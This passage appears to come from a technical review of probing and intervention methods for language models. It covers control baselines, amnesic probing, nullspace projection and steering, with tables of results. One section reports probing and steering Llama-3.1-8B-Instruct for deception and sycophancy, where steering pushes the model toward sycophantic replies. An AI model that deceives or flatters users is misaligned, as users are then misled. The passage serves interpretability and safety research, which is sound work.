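Memorisation is also only one kind of complexity. The attention probe that selects the most plausible of four options needs only one query and four value vectors, and strong weight decay might barely affect it. It could fall at the simple end of the curve and have a short code, even though the probe, rather than the language model, makes the final choice.

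## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Control tasks, input baselines and description length examine only the probe, so they can't show whether the model uses what the probe reads. For example, Pimentel and colleagues' probe could extract most of a syntax tree from BERT, but none of BERT's attention heads had weights that closely resembled a syntax tree. To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes.

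### Information the task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on a task where a property could not help them, then probed for that property. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. To make tense useless, the researchers kept only the training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They trained comparison models on equally large samples of ordinary pairs, and did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. These are the probe accuracies for a recurrent network that averages its hidden states, with chance at 50%:

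| Property | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The probes read each property about equally well whether or not it could help with the task. They can't have done this by memorising words, because the researchers used different target words to train and test them. A probe can therefore be selective and still read something irrelevant to the model's task.

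Much of the information came from the models' pretrained word embeddings. When Ravichander and colleagues trained a network of the same design on the full dataset, starting from random embeddings, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Tense wasn't perfectly constant, since the rules they used to identify it agreed with the probing benchmark's labels on only 89% of sentences. But they also found, in synthetic data, that models encode a property well above chance even when it is random noise with respect to the task.

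### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for use by removing a property from the hidden states:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Project the hidden states so that they no longer vary along any direction the classifier used. For a single direction $\hat w$ of length 1, this gives $h' = h - (\hat w^\top h)\,\hat w$.
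3. Train a new classifier on the result and remove its directions too. Repeat until the classifier is within one point of always choosing the most common label.
4. Pass the final hidden states through the rest of the model and measure how its output changes.

The first three steps are called iterative nullspace projection. Removing many directions can damage a model regardless of what information they carry, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The damage is evidence that the model uses the property only if it exceeds the damage from removing random directions.

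They applied the method to BERT's last layer, whose hidden states have 768 entries, and measured how often BERT predicted the right word when it could see that word in the input:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removing random directions | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
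| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 94.1% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |

A probe could identify where phrases start far more accurately than the 59.3% it would get by always giving the most common answer, yet removing that information didn't hurt BERT's predictions. Removing information about the 45 part-of-speech tags lowered BERT's accuracy by 82 points, but removing the same number of random directions lowered it by 38, so the random control is needed to judge how much of the drop came from losing the tag information.

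Probe accuracy was not significantly correlated with a property's importance across six properties, but with so few, the test could have detected only a very strong correlation.

A removed direction may also carry information that correlates with the property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. Word-prediction accuracy fully recovered for the 12 part-of-speech tags. For labels of grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.8%, so the removal had destroyed other information too. They call this a selectivity control, but it is unrelated to the selectivity that control tasks measure.

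### Removing one direction is not enough

Many studies remove only the direction that a single probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this fails, using the example of a hidden state that stores a label $y$ twice, $h = (y, y)$. If the probe reads the first entry, removing its direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read $y$ from the second entry. The model's accuracy collapses if it reads the first entry and doesn't change if it reads the second. The hidden state still contains the label in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model depends on it.

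To find out how often this happens, Jiang trained small four-layer models with hidden states of width 128. They included transformers, recurrent networks and Mamba, an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention. At each position in a sequence, the models had to output either the parity of the bits so far, the combined result of a series of reorderings of three objects, or the current depth of nested brackets. Jiang trained each of the 15 combinations of model and task with four random seeds.

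After removing one direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered hidden states. In 58 of the 60 runs, its accuracy was within 2 percentage points of the original. Accuracy rose from 98.7% to 98.8% for Mamba on parity and stayed at 100% for the transformer on brackets.

Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection, with a limit of 100 directions, and compared it with removing random directions. In the table, 0% means no loss of task accuracy and 100% means a fall to chance:

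| Model and task | 32 probe directions | 32 random directions | All probe directions found | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, parity | 52% | 0% | 95% | 0.1% |
| Transformer, reorderings | 49% | 0.4% | 97% | 4% |
| Transformer, brackets | 83% | 4% | 93% | 59% |
| Mamba, parity | 37% | 0% | 46% | 0% |

Removing a single direction caused a loss of at most 4.9% on parity and reorderings. An appendix reports much larger single-direction losses on parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, without explaining the difference. On brackets, the comparison at 32 directions is more useful than the one at 100, because removing 100 of the 128 directions is destructive even when they are chosen at random.

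The probes in these experiments predict the same label that the models learned to output, usually from the last layer for parity and reorderings. The models almost certainly need that information there, so a loss near zero from removing one direction must be misleading. For the same reason, the large losses after fuller removal were almost guaranteed. These losses support the method, but they are weak evidence about properties that a model never has to output, such as tense or deception.

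The information a probe reads is harder to erase from larger models. Jiang fine-tuned the transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M on parity, then removed up to 256 of 768 directions. The models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy above chance, respectively, compared with 2% and 1% when random directions were removed. But across parity and brackets, a new probe did no better than chance in only 4 of 16 runs.

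As a selectivity control, Jiang trained probes on labels taken from other sequences, which kept each position's label frequencies but broke the link to the input. These control probes scored within 0.25 percentage points of the score expected from position alone, while the probes trained on the true labels reached 94 to 100%, so position doesn't explain the real probes' scores. Like other shuffled-label tests, this control can't measure memorisation.

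### Which direction to change in an attention probe

A linear probe has one direction for a yes-or-no label, and even that direction can be a poor choice for an intervention. Mehrafarin and Konstas point out that a classifier's weights also cancel noise, so they need not point along the difference between the classes. Suppose a hidden state is $(y + n,\ n)$, where $n$ is noise. The weights $(1, -1)$ recover $y$ exactly, but the two classes differ only in the first entry. Adding $(1, -1)$ to the hidden state would also lower the second entry, which does not depend on $y$.

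The value vector of an attention probe has the same problem, and the query vector adds another. For a one-head probe with output $f = \sum_j \alpha_j v^\top x_j$, the effect of a small change in token $j$'s hidden state is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = \alpha_j\left[\,v + (v^\top x_j - f)\,q\,\right]$$

The direction that changes the output fastest is a mixture of $v$ and $q$ that differs from token to token. In the earlier example with one informative token in a hundred, the output is 9.68. For the informative token, the mixture is mostly $v$. For each of the others, the query term is almost ten times as large as the value term and has the opposite sign, so the quickest way to raise the output is to lower that token's attention weight. If an MLP comes before the attention step, even $v$ and $q$ don't correspond to fixed directions in the hidden state.

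Removing either $q$ or $v$ from the tokens can disable the probe without removing the information. If $q$ and $v$ are at right angles, removing $q$ from every token turns the probe into a mean-pooled one, which weights all tokens equally. The output drops from 9.68 to 0.1, although the informative token's vote is still 10. Removing $v$ sets every vote to zero, but a probe with another value vector may still be able to read the label.

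It is also unclear which tokens to change. The attention weights identify the tokens that the probe reads, but the model may read copies of that information at other tokens. Changing every token reaches those copies but does more damage, so for a fair comparison the random directions must be removed from the same tokens.

A researcher could adapt amnesic probing by training an attention probe, removing its value vector from every token, and repeating until new attention probes can't predict the label. A last-token or mean-pooled probe would be too weak to confirm the removal because it might miss a label that is still readable at a few tokens. But attention probes sometimes fail to train even when the information is there, which would look like successful removal. Each round would need several seeds and a check of the training loss.

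### Steering with an attention probe's value vector

Steering adds a direction to the hidden states, rather than removing one, to see whether the model's behaviour shifts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three kinds of direction: the difference between the average hidden states with and without a behaviour, the weight vector of a mean-pooled logistic regression probe, and an attention probe's value vector (the weights of its linear head) averaged over three seeds. The attention probe's query vector influenced which value vector the probe learned, but it was not used in the steering.

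They refitted each direction at five neighbouring layers and added it at every token of a transcript that didn't show the behaviour. The model then answered whether the transcript did show it. An effect of 0 means that its answer didn't change, and 1 means that it moved as far as the usual gap between transcripts without and with the behaviour. These are the effects at the largest strength they tried:

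| Behaviour and test set | Difference of means | Logistic regression | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, similar to training | 1.53 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Deception, role-playing | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| High stakes, similar to training | 1.57 | 1.39 | 1.54 |
| High stakes, real conversations | 1.34 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Sycophancy, similar to training | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.81 |

The attention probe's direction had a larger effect than the logistic regression direction in every row, and for sycophancy it also had a larger effect than the difference of means. The researchers suggest that the attention probe learned its direction from the final words, where sycophantic and candid replies differ, while mean pooling diluted them. They didn't steer with a direction fitted only at the last token, which might have worked just as well.

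To test whether steering changes the model's behavior as well as its judgments of transcripts, the researchers had the model write replies while steered, and another language model scored them from 1 to 10. Steering with the attention probe's direction raised the sycophancy score only from 1.08 to 1.17. It raised the high-stakes score from 4.1 to 5.3, about the same as with logistic regression, while the difference of means raised it to 7.5. The model's behavior and its judgments can also move in opposite directions. At half the maximum strength, the difference of means raised the sycophancy score to 9.7 but made the model less likely to call the transcripts sycophantic. At that strength, the replies were also largely incoherent.

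The comparison between directions has two further weaknesses. The researchers report no random direction as a control, so it's unclear how much of each effect a push of the same size in any direction would have produced. They also scaled each direction to cover the gap between the two classes. If they measured that gap along each direction, a direction at an angle $\phi$ to the difference of means would get a push only $\cos\phi$ times as long as the push along the difference of means. The difference of means would then get the longest push, which could explain part of its larger effect.

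Mehrafarin and Konstas found a case where a probe generalises across questions but a steering direction doesn't. They prompted Llama and Qwen to answer immediately, and steered them by rotating the prompt's last hidden state. In one test, each question had its own direction, built from hidden states in the model's reasoning that did and didn't recover the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen. Much of this gain is to be expected, because they had already selected hidden states that produced the right answer. When they averaged the directions over all questions in a task, accuracy was 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen, no better than without steering. However, one linear probe per task could still distinguish hidden states that recovered the correct answer from those that didn't on new questions.

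### What a positive or negative result supports

If removing a property's directions hurts the model's performance more than removing the same number of random ones, the model's output depends on something in those directions, at that layer and on those inputs, though it may be only a correlate of the property. The result also doesn't show whether the model or an attention probe combines the information into an answer. In the earlier example of a probe that picks the most plausible of four options, removing plausibility would hurt the model's answers even if the model hadn't yet compared the options at that layer.

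Successful steering is evidence that changing a direction is enough to change the output, but the model may not normally rely on that direction. Jiang cites earlier work in which changing a subspace altered the output through a normally dormant pathway. In fine-tuned Mamba-130M on parity, removing the probe's direction at the second-to-last layer had almost no effect. Replacing a whole hidden state there with one from another input moved the output 97.5% of the way to that input's output.

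If removing the directions a probe reads does not hurt the model's performance, the result is informative only if a newly trained probe also fails to read the property. Even then, it supports only the claim that the model can produce those outputs without a linearly readable copy of the property at that layer. One of Jiang's four Mamba models on parity met this condition. After 23 directions were removed, a new probe scored 51.4%, with chance at 50%, yet the model lost no accuracy. The model may have used a nonlinear form of the information, although this was its last layer, so little computation remained to decode it.

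The model may also have used the property in an earlier layer or be able to rebuild it in a later one. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing information about phrase boundaries harmed its predictions most in the middle layers. When BERT could see the words, Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from each of the first seven layers in turn. New probes on the layers above came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy.

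Failed steering is even weaker evidence, because the intervention may have been too weak, applied at the wrong tokens, or applied along a direction that the probe can read but the model doesn't use.
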